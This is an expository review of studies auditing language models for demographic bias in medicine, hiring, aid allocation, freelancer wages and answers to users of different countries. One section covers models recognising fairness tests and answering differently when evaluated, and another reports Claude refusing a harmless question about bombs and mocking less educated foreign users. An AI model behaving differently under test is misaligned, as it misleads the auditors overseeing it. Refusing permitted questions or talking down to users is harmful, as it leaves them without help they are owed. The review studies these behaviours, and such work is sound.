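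The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. It tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning on and others with it off. Of 1,386 comparisons between groups, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after controlling the false discovery rate.

The next table shows how many differences the researchers could confirm were within a given limit. It covers the 50 clinician-written cases, with 238 comparisons for each outcome.

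| Outcome | Limit | Comparisons shown to be within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose recommended | 5 percentage points | 118 |

This is strong evidence that these models rated pain almost equally in this task. The researchers acknowledge that the one-point limit is generous, because they based it on how much change matters to an individual patient with chronic pain, so the quarter-point result is more convincing.

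The evidence on opioids is weaker. The limit on the difference would have to be about 16 percentage points to cover every comparison, and a gap that large could be a serious difference in treatment. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered an opioid in at least 95 per cent of answers about White men, so the decision was seldom in doubt and a patient's group had little room to influence it.

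Six differences remained statistically significant after the Holm correction, which the researchers applied separately to each set of seven comparisons. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and women about ten percentage points more often than to White men. A new audit of just these six differences could show whether they are real.

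Young and Matthews also compared flip rates with the instability floor. When the two answers used different seeds, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. The equivalence tests are better evidence than this small excess because, for a yes-or-no decision, an excess of 0.005 could come from a typical difference of about seven percentage points, in either direction, in the rate of yes answers (the square root of 0.005 is about 0.07).

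A flip rate measured with the same seed for both answers isn't directly comparable to a floor measured with different seeds. In the first study, changing the name flipped 8.6 per cent of Ministral 3's opioid decisions when both answers used the same seed, below the floor of 16 per cent. With different seeds, the flip rate rose to 18.9 per cent, because the shared seed had hidden much of the model's instability.

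The audit was exploratory, and the researchers finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They asked for short answers in a fixed format, so the findings may not apply to longer medical advice. Each case had only one age, so the audit can't show whether the models treat older patients differently.

Recommendations differed far more between models than between groups of patients. For White men in the 50 clinician-written cases with race and sex stated, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93 per cent. When the researchers used a higher-precision copy of Gemma 3 12B through an outside company, its figure rose to 31 per cent. The software and prompt format had also changed, so the precision may not have been the cause. A hospital that audits one configuration would need to repeat the audit before switching to another,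 even if the model's name stays the same.

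## How the form of the question changes the result

Audits of the same AI models have reached opposite conclusions about bias in hiring. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed the names and pronouns on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and asked models to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models, including GPT-3.5, generally rated women and ethnic minorities moderately higher than men and White people.

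Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, found that GPT-3.5's bias depended on the question. When they listed eight people with similar education and experience and asked the model to pick one, it chose White women more often than any other group in 28 of 40 occupations. When they asked for a salary for one person at a time, it usually suggested slightly lower salaries for women than for men with the same biography. Llama 3 70B followed the same pattern.

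In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that the format of an audit can cause such conflicts. Lukk compares eight earlier audits, including one by Lippens and others by separate teams led by Tamkin, Salinas, Armstrong, Haozhe An and Jiafu An.

| Audit | Question | Applicants per prompt | Models | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating | One | 8 | Women and minorities |
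| Tamkin and colleagues | Yes or no | One | Claude 2.0 | Women and minorities |
| Haozhe An and colleagues | Yes or no | One | 5 | Advantaged groups |
| Salinas and colleagues | Rating | One | 6 | Advantaged groups |
| Lippens | Rating | One | GPT-3.5 | Advantaged groups |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rating | One | GPT-3.5 | Advantaged groups |
| Jiafu An and colleagues | Rating | Several | 5 | Women, but not Black men |
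| Nghiem and colleagues | Both | One or several | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | Mixed |

Format can't be the whole explanation, because the six audits with a clear direction all asked about one applicant at a time, yet they split two to four. The age of the models doesn't fully explain the split either. Gao and colleagues put the same yes-or-no question to every model and found that GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, whereas Gaebler's ratings from GPT-3.5 favoured women. These audits also used different applications and names. Isolating the effect of format requires giving the same cases to the same models in several formats.

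### Lukk's test with requests for aid

Lukk did this in July 2026 with 600 invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. There were 15 scenarios, each with five accounts of how the person got into trouble. In one, somebody without a car has lost work and can't pay the rent. The cause is either not given or is an accident, a repair the person put off, a drink-driving crash, or a drink-driving crash followed by counselling. Lukk combined these 75 texts with names suggesting four races and two genders.

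Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, and small and open models, did three tasks. They rated the priority of one request from 1 to 5, ranked two to five requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the same two to five people.

Lukk presented the requests for ranking and dividing in two ways. In a transparent audit, the requests in a prompt are identical except for the names. In a disguised audit, the people also have different problems, so the comparison is less obvious. One prompt might give the broken-down car to a Black woman and a lost job to a White woman, and another might do the reverse. Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each problem and in each place on the list. This makes the average over all the disguised prompts a fair comparison, even though no single prompt is one.

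The next table compares each group with White claimants and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A positive figure means the group did better.

| Group | Rating, one at a time (points) | Ranking, side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

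Only Asian claimants had a significant advantage in one format and a significant disadvantage in the other. The effects are very small, since 0.067 positions is a loss of one place in every fifteen rankings. The models rated requests one at a time but ranked them together, so the reversal could come from the difference between rating and ranking or from the presence of other claimants.

The contrast was much larger when models divided money. In transparent prompts that varied race or gender, the typical model gave everybody the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and split the money equally in only 32 to 38 per cent of the prompts that varied race. In disguised prompts, the typical model split the money equally in 2 per cent of race comparisons and 28 per cent of gender comparisons. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between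 men and women rose from $25 to $102. When four people share $10,000, $121 is about 5 per cent of the average share. People whose troubles had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had caused their own troubles.

Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so the $121 figure doesn't show that the models favoured White claimants. Random variation also adds to this average instead of cancelling out. Equal splitting leaves no room for such variation in the transparent prompts, so some of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise. Running the disguised prompts with four names from the same group would have shown how much.

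Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognised a test, responded to the prompts' resemblance to bias tests in their training data, or been right to split the money equally because identical needs deserve identical help. Lukk notes that models split the money equally in only 3 per cent of transparent prompts that varied the cause of the need. But the cause of someone's need, unlike their name, is a plausible reason to give them more or less money, so this comparison can't show that the models were reacting to race or gender in particular.

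### Forbidding ties

Lukk's ranking task didn't allow ties, though some models gave them in 6.8 per cent of the transparent race prompts but only 0.06 per cent of the disguised ones. When an auditor forbids ties between equal candidates, the model has to choose on some other basis.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare pairs of résumés for jobs in Sydney. The résumés in each pair differed only in a closing section on community activities and interests. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

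Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is reasonable if the question is whether the models rate one group as better qualified. But an employer with one interview slot has to choose, and consistently breaking ties against one group would do real harm.

Forced choices can also exaggerate weak associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, argue from research on people that comparisons reveal biases which separate judgements miss. GPT-4 correctly answered 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions on a standard bias test by saying there was not enough information. But when Bai and colleagues asked it which of two candidates should apply to be an executive and which a secretary, it more often suggested the executive job for the White candidate and the secretarial one for the Black candidate. Since GPT-4 had to assign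 one job to each candidate, even a slight leaning could decide the answer.

Allowing a neutral answer doesn't necessarily remove a model's bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) let models decline to answer questions about stereotypes. When the models did answer, their preferences closely resembled those they had shown when they had to choose. A high rate of ties or refusals is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

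### A test in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting emergency patients by urgency). They combined the 40 names from Lukk's study with twelve applications per field that contained no other sign of race or gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered most of the study's 40,726 requests on these applications. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four with ties allowed.

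The researchers planned 36 comparisons in total. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after correction. Their main test was whether Black job applicants would do better in ratings than in rankings. The estimated difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.15 to 0.17) was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

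Black applicants received slightly higher ratings than White ones, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the advantage Lukk found. Either result would have been significant on its own, so a small advantage may well be real.

After seeing the first results, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 groups of job applications to the original 150 to measure rankings more precisely. An equivalence test on the combined sample put the gap between Black and White applicants within 0.052 positions in either direction. They had set the limit for equivalence at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study.

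However, Lukk found that penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black claimants, so Lukk's results gave little reason to expect the penalty for Black job applicants that the equivalence test rules out. For Asian job applicants, the difference between ratings and rankings could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the reversal Lukk found could still occur in hiring.

The lending and triage results could have missed larger biases, because the smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times Lukk's figure. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, which Lukk had forbidden, so they can't rule out a reversal that appears only when the model is forced to choose. They didn't ask the models to divide money, the task on which Lukk found the largest difference between transparent and disguised prompts.

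They reran some of Lukk's aid requests on their five models. Asian claimants again ranked lower and Black claimants again received higher ratings, but neither result was statistically significant. The original reversal may depend on something about requests for aid, or it may have been partly chance.

To check that their analysis could detect bias, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. Its estimates for gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is only about 0.06 on this scale, so the study would have detected a large bias but not one of the size in dispute.

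In another check, rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the gap between Black and White job applicants when the researchers compared the same applications. The averages after rewording, 3.01 for Black applicants and 3.43 for White ones, had briefly caused a false alarm. The schedule for this check had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, and the same applications had scored 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. Any auditor who tests only a sample of the combinations of names and applications could make this mistake.

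### The advantage of being listed first

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

The order of the options may matter more in longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models chose options nearer the top as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models used to match résumés to jobs do better when the right résumé appears near the beginning.

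Auditors usually rotate the order of applicants so that it doesn't distort comparisons between groups. This is right for measuring the effect of a name, but the audit can then miss unfairness that the order may cause in the product. For example, if an employer lists applicants alphabetically, those whose surnames start with A or B gain an advantage, and surnames are not spread evenly between ethnic groups. An auditor should therefore report the effect of position separately and find out how the product orders its applicants.

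### Whether models recognise the test

An employer who relies on an audit needs the model to treat real applicants the same way it treated the fictional applicants in the audit. If a model detects bias tests and answers them more carefully than other requests, a good result shows only how it behaves when tested.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier prompts and asked what each prompt was for. In one version of the question, the models chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test. In the other, they answered in their own words.

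| Four applications in the prompt | Tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same text apart from a hobby or neighbourhood, names from one group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different texts, names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different texts, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

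The models chose "fairness test" from the list 74 per cent of the time in the last row, even though it contains no comparison between groups. Offering that answer evidently encouraged them to give it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warned that asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test. The answers in the models' own words are more informative and suggest the disguise worked.

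The ties in the top row don't establish that the models are fair, because the models also tied every group of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the content is the same and the instructions allow equal ranks, a tie is the obvious answer. It doesn't show how a name would affect the choice between two applicants with different strengths, which is the choice an employer faces. These prompts also can't show whether the models tied the applications because they recognised a test, since they nearly always recognised one when the texts matched.

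Other research shows that models can tell tests from ordinary use and may answer differently when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed to some degree between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias unrelated to demographic groups. An auditor could add the same statement to half of the prompts. If the gap between groups is smaller in that half, the model's behaviour in a test it recognises is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

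Gao and Kreiss (2025) found a similar effect for gender in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They asked six open models which pronoun fitted a person with a trait such as long hair or a moustache, and varied how much the prompt resembled a bias test. More test-like prompts led to more "they" and less "he", and small changes to prompts from earlier studies sometimes reversed the measured bias. A model may have learned that text resembling a bias test usually comes with gender-neutral language. That would be enough to distort an audit, and Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected they were being tested.

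### Even-handed models or blind tests

The small gaps in these audits could mean that current models are mostly even-handed, or that the tests fail to reveal their biases. Side-by-side prompts that make the comparison obvious can't distinguish between these explanations, because a biased model might also rate identical applications equally.

The best evidence that the models are even-handed comes from applications judged one at a time and from disguised rankings. When judging one application at a time, the models never described the task as a fairness test, yet Vohra and Ravikiran found only small differences in ratings and almost none in yes-or-no decisions. It is therefore unlikely that the differences were small because the models recognised a test, although a model might recognise one without mentioning it. The names may also have been too weak a signal to produce larger differences.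 *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) also found small but measurable biases linked to names in a model built for screening applicants.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that simple tests can miss a large bias. The researchers gave models one résumé at a time, with instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no racial gap. When they added details about the employer, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the decision, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

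The biases that emerged always favoured Black and female applicants, so realistic prompts did not uncover a hidden preference for White men. The study also does not show that recognition kept the gap small in the simpler prompts, because the added details could have changed the decisions in other ways. For instance, when interviews are strictly limited, a small preference can affect who gets one more often.

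Format doesn't always change the result. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés with subtle signs of ethnicity and gender. Chinese and White candidates generally ranked highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest, whether the models compared résumés directly or scored them and drew up a shortlist. The researchers concluded that the models inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages listed on the résumés, though Chen and Xiao object that the study never tested the other clues separately. An extra language can be a qualification, so part of the gap in rankings may not be bias.

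The evidence suggests that current models are mostly even-handed when they rate or rank short applications that signal race by name. This doesn't justify certifying a product that uses a longer prompt, a strict quota or another way of choosing applicants. An auditor of such a product should use its actual instructions and format. If the product compares several applicants at once, the auditor should vary their qualifications as well as their names, and run the same comparison with names from a single group to see how large a gap arises by chance.

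## Age and location

Differences in a model's answers by age or location are harder to judge than differences by gender, because age and location can be relevant to the answer. Suggesting different pay for Emily and Greg is hard to defend when their résumés are identical. But a 60-year-old has usually worked longer than a 22-year-old, and a good wage in Manila may be a poor one in San Francisco. An auditor who changes age or location in a prompt has to decide how much the answer should change before calling a difference bias.

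### What age and location tell a model

In medicine, ignoring age would often be a mistake, because many conditions are more dangerous in old age. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* notes that GPT recommended urgent care more often to older people and lists this as age bias, but some of that difference may be good advice.

Age is also continuous, while most audits compare groups, so the result can depend on where the auditor sets the boundaries between groups. Suppose a model shortlists 40 per cent of applicants aged 25, 60 per cent of those aged 35 or 45, 50 per cent of those aged 55 and 40 per cent of those aged 65. With equal numbers at each age, the average is 50 per cent both under and over 40. An auditor who compared only those two groups would find no gap, even though the model is a third less likely to shortlist someone aged 65 than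 someone aged 45. Testing many ages and plotting the results is safer.

Location can refer to the user, the subject or a place that the user asks about.

| Whose location | Example | When the answer should differ |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | A tenant asks a chatbot about eviction | When the law or local services differ |
| The subject's | An employer asks what to pay a freelancer in Manila | Only if pay should follow local wages |
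| The place asked about | An owner asks what a house is worth | When prices differ, but not because of the neighbours' ethnicity |

The risk in the house-price example is real. The main prompt in *Online Appendix to Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* gives the model a house's zip code and tells it to use its knowledge of "the neighborhood's demographics and characteristics". House prices normally vary by location, but this prompt could lead the model to value a house partly by who lives nearby.

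Discrimination law seldom protects location itself, but location can be a proxy for national or ethnic origin. Location and origin do not always match, since a Filipino may live in California. An auditor has to vary them separately to find out which one a model responds to.

### The freelancer audit

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, in *When AI Sets Wages* (2025), tested for bias by gender, location and age on one task. They collected 60,000 profiles from a large freelancing platform, taking the first 10,000 listed in each of six fields, including bookkeeping, graphic design and data analytics. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for "the right hourly rate" for each freelancer, with instructions to base it on the person's services, skills, experience level and location.

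The freelancers asked for an average of $23.60 an hour, and all eight models set higher rates on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was the closest, at $30.72, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was the furthest away, at $45.77.

To test for bias, the researchers made copies of each profile that differed in one detail. They give detailed results only for GPT-4o but report similar patterns for the other models.

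To test for gender bias, the researchers removed any existing names and added a sentence such as "Hi! My name is Emma" or "Hi! My name is Liam", using a common name for the freelancer's country. Recommended rates for men and women didn't differ significantly in any model or field. GPT-4o showed no gap even when told to adjust the rate for the freelancer's gender. A gap appeared only when it was told that one sex charged much more and that its rates must reflect this. It then recommended 22.2 per cent more for women or 19.8 per cent more for men, depending on which sex the prompt favoured.

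The location test used 4,876 American and 10,694 Philippine listings and gave each one seven labels: six countries and "Not specified". GPT-4o recommended an average of $19.07 for the Philippine listings with their real label and $39.40 with the United States label. Relabelling the American listings as Philippine lowered their average from $71.12 to $32.81.

To test for age bias, the researchers added "Hi! I am 22 years old" to the profile, then changed the age to 37 and 60. GPT-4o recommended rates of $25.21 at 22, $34.07 at 37 and $36.80 at 60. The paper reports a gap of 45.97 per cent between ages 22 and 60, which matches these figures, but it also gives averages of $26.29 for age 22 and $35.36 for age 60, which would make the gap 34.5 per cent. Profiles with no stated age received rates closest to those for 37-year-olds.

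The researchers then tried to remove the two gaps, first with a polite request to ignore the characteristic and then with a forceful instruction headed "IMPORTANT".

| Comparison | Gap with the original prompt | After a request to ignore it | After a forceful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States over the Philippines (Philippine listings) | 106.6% | 54.1% | 24.7% |
| Age 60 over age 22 | 46.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |

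The request to ignore location narrowed the gap mainly by raising the lower rate. The average for Philippine listings under their real label rose from $19.07 to $24.70, while the average for the same listings labelled American fell only from $39.40 to $38.12.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that prompts can greatly reduce location bias but that age bias seems deeply embedded in the models' training. The design of the age test suggests a simpler explanation for the age result.

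### Why the age gap persisted

Before adding the ages, the researchers used ChatGPT to remove every sign of how long each freelancer had worked, such as graduation dates or the phrase "10+ years". This prevented contradictions such as a 22-year-old with two decades of experience. But they still instructed the model to consider experience, and age was now almost the only clue to it.

The recommendation rises by $8.86 between ages 22 and 37, or about 59 cents per year of age, but by only $2.73 between 37 and 60, or about 12 cents per year. Pay usually grows fastest early in a career, so a model that used age to guess experience could easily produce this curve. A general preference for older people would not obviously level off like this.

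The instruction to ignore age may have failed for the same reason. The earlier instruction to consider experience was still in place, and age was still the only information about it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that age may be "deeply intertwined with correlated attributes", which is easier to defend than their claim about training. They could have distinguished the two explanations by restoring the experience information and rerunning the test.

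This wouldn't make the recommendations fair to everyone. The rate would be too low for a 22-year-old who has written software since the age of 14 and too high for a 60-year-old who took up programming last year. A higher rate doesn't necessarily help, either. A freelancer who asks for it may get less work, and a model that associates older people with higher costs might recommend against hiring them.

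### Two people with identical careers

An audit cannot test for age bias by comparing a 22-year-old and a 60-year-old with identical careers, because no such pair can exist. A 22-year-old cannot have 20 years' experience as an accountant, and a 60-year-old with only one year's experience has almost four decades to account for.

The auditor could leave those decades blank, but a model may then infer long unemployment, years spent caring for family or a career the applicant chose not to mention. Filling them with another job, such as teaching, gives the older applicant skills the younger one lacks. The one-year career is also an ordinary start at 22 but suggests a change of direction at 60.

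A simple equation shows why the problem can't be solved by choosing better résumés:

experience = age − age at starting work − years out of work

If two people have the same amount of work experience but different ages, they must also differ in the age at which they started work or in how long they spent out of work. The auditor can choose which of these to vary but can't hold both equal.

Smaller age gaps make the comparison more believable. An accountant of 45 and one of 60 could each plausibly have 15 years' experience. The auditor could write profiles with several lengths of experience at each age, leaving out impossible combinations, and include a version that omits experience. Suppose a model recommends $34 at 45 and $37 at 60 when experience is omitted, but $36 at both ages when each profile states 15 years. The model was probably using age to estimate experience. If the $3 gap remained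 when both profiles stated 15 years, the auditor would have better evidence that the model responds to age itself, or to what it infers about the years the profiles leave unexplained.

How the auditor states age also matters. Few freelancers begin a profile by saying they are 60. A graduation date is a more natural cue on a résumé, but it also shows how recent the person's education is.

Comparing older and younger workers with equal recent experience may still hide some unfairness. If earlier employers pushed older workers out of their jobs, holding recent experience equal risks included-variable bias. The auditor should therefore publish the gap between the age groups both with and without recent experience held equal.

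### What a fair rate in Manila would be

The location test has a different weakness: the researchers told the model to use location, so the gap partly shows that it followed instructions. Even the "ignore" versions kept the original instruction, so the model received contradictory instructions. To find out whether a model uses location unprompted, a platform would have to delete the instruction to use location and leave the country in the profile.

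Whether the two rates should be equal depends on what "the right hourly rate" means. If it means the value of the work to a client, location is irrelevant to most of these jobs, because a client gets the same logo from a designer in Manila as from one in Ohio. If it means a rate likely to get the freelancer work, local competition and living costs may matter. A fair benchmark would then be what clients actually pay similar freelancers in each country, but the platform data contained only asking prices.

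The gap already existed in the freelancers' own asking prices. American freelancers asked for an average of $58.76 and Philippine ones for $12.41, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. GPT-4o's rates for the same unaltered listings had a ratio of 3.7 to 1. A Philippine freelancer who followed its advice would typically ask for about 50% more than before, but still only about half as much as an American with the same profile.

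In the relabelling test, changing the country label roughly doubled or halved the rate, depending on the direction. The rest of the 3.7 ratio, a factor of about 1.8, came from other differences between the listings, including services, skills and experience. The researchers don't say whether they removed other clues to location or changed the city along with the country. A listing that mentions Manila but carries an American label may therefore understate the effect.

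Cohen and colleagues also asked for reasons. For one photo editor, GPT-4o recommended $35 an hour when the profile was labeled American and $25 when it was labeled Philippine. It attributed the lower rate partly to the Philippines' "cost-effective labor" and advised the freelancer to charge less to "build initial momentum", although the profile claimed more than 500 completed jobs. The country may have affected how the model weighed the freelancer's experience, which would be hard to justify under either meaning of a fair rate. But a model's explanation is only weak evidence of how it arrived at a number.

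### Résumés that make women younger

Age can also affect an audit of gender even when the prompt doesn't mention age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) note that US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. But in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, they found that women consistently appeared younger. On the film site IMDb, for example, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones.

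Language models had learned a similar association. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

The researchers also had ChatGPT write résumés for men and women. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, it produced about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, and it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them less experience. When it then rated the résumés, it scored older men more highly.

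The prompts gave ChatGPT no reason to make the women younger, so this age gap is easier to call a bias than the one in the freelancer audit. The ratings are harder to interpret. Stanford (2025) stresses that the men's and women's résumés started from the same information, but the finished résumés differed, so a higher rating might reflect the extra experience ChatGPT had invented for the men.

An age difference of 1.6 years is small. At the rates GPT-4o recommended to freelancers, it would be worth roughly 95 cents an hour between the ages of 22 and 37 and 19 cents an hour after that, although this is only a rough guide because the tasks were different. The difference would still affect a woman who used a chatbot to write her résumé and didn't notice that it had left out some of her experience.

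An audit of a tool that writes résumés should let the tool fill in age and experience, then compare what it adds for men and women. If the auditor supplies the same age and experience for both, the audit can't detect a difference in what the tool would have added. Age and experience should be held equal when the tool being audited rates résumés.

### Age discrimination in US law

The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, but the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) that it doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. GPT-4o's higher rates for 60-year-olds would therefore not break the act, which generally doesn't cover independent contractors such as freelancers anyway. EU law also protects younger people, but lets employers justify some differences based on age or seniority.

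In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who bases a decision on years of service isn't necessarily basing it on age, even though the two usually rise together. An auditor checking whether a hiring model might break the law should look for worse outcomes for people over 40 and check whether a factor such as experience explains them.

The most closely watched American case on AI and age is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is based in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI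 Bias Suit*).

In May 2025, the court preliminarily approved a collective action on age, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear the motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

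Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The missing ages are a serious gap for an auditor. Graduation dates could give a rough estimate of age, but many applicants leave them out, and older applicants have more reason to do so.

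Workday also says in its filing that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people who join a lawsuit over rejected applications will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. A useful test would need records of every applicant, including the successful ones. An auditor could then compare how the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants changed when an employer switched a feature on with how it changed over the same period at employers that never did.

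### Users from outside the United States

The freelancers were the subjects of GPT-4o's recommendations, not its users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether models give worse answers to users from other countries. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on science and 817 on common misconceptions.

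This task avoids the difficulty with wages because the water cycle works the same way in Iran and in Texas. The user's country therefore doesn't justify a less accurate answer.

To compare countries, the researchers adapted the online biographies of real PhD students and wrote others for people with little education. The table shows how often Claude answered the science questions correctly, averaged across the male and female versions. With no biography, Claude scored 95.6 per cent.

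| User's country | Highly educated user | Less educated user |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| China | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| Iran | 92.1% | 80.0% |

Country made little difference to how well the models performed for highly educated users, except those from Iran. On the questions about misconceptions, Claude did better with biographies of Chinese PhD students than with no biography. The paper's claim that models underperform for users from outside the United States is therefore too broad. The researchers also chose countries where they expected to find differences, so the results can't be averaged into a figure for users outside the United States in general.

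The gap was far larger among less educated users, but only in Claude. GPT-4's science scores for less educated users from all three countries ranged from 93.1 to 94.1 per cent.

Another test used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. Less education lowered Claude's science score by 2.4 points for an American and by 25.5 points for an Iranian. An audit that tested only nationality among graduates, or only education among Americans, would have missed most of this effect.

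Llama's results in the same test show the risk of reading too much into one biography. It answered 88.7 per cent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 67.4 per cent for the highly educated American, 74.3 per cent for the less educated American and 77.0 per cent for the highly educated Iranian. The added text seems to have disrupted a small model in ways that had little to do with the user's status.

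Claude also refused to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no user biography. One such user, from Russia, asked only which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, and Claude replied that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of its refusals to less educated users.

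In some of these replies, Claude seems to have misunderstood the prompt. The biography of a Russian villager began "Hello, my name is Alexei", and the question followed without any explanation. In one reply, Claude described life "in my village" and claimed to know little about money. It may have treated the biography as a part to play and given poor answers to stay in character. This can't explain every case, because in another reply Claude addressed the user as Alexei. The auditor could test this explanation by labelling the biography as information about the user.

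The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge. Alexei's combined nationality with little schooling and broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but all three models date from 2024 or earlier. The study is good evidence that a model can give some users worse answers to factual questions, but it doesn't show whether current models do.

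### Language and place

The MIT researchers asked every question in English, although many people outside the United States would use another language. An audit in two languages can show whether a bias found in one also appears in the other. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with invented emergency calls in English and Mandarin.

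Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, rated the priority of calls in 15 pairs from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). In five pairs, one version added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version changed a man to a woman. In the remaining five, one version described the suspect as Black and the other didn't mention race. The researchers ran each version 30 times in each language, producing 19,800 answers.

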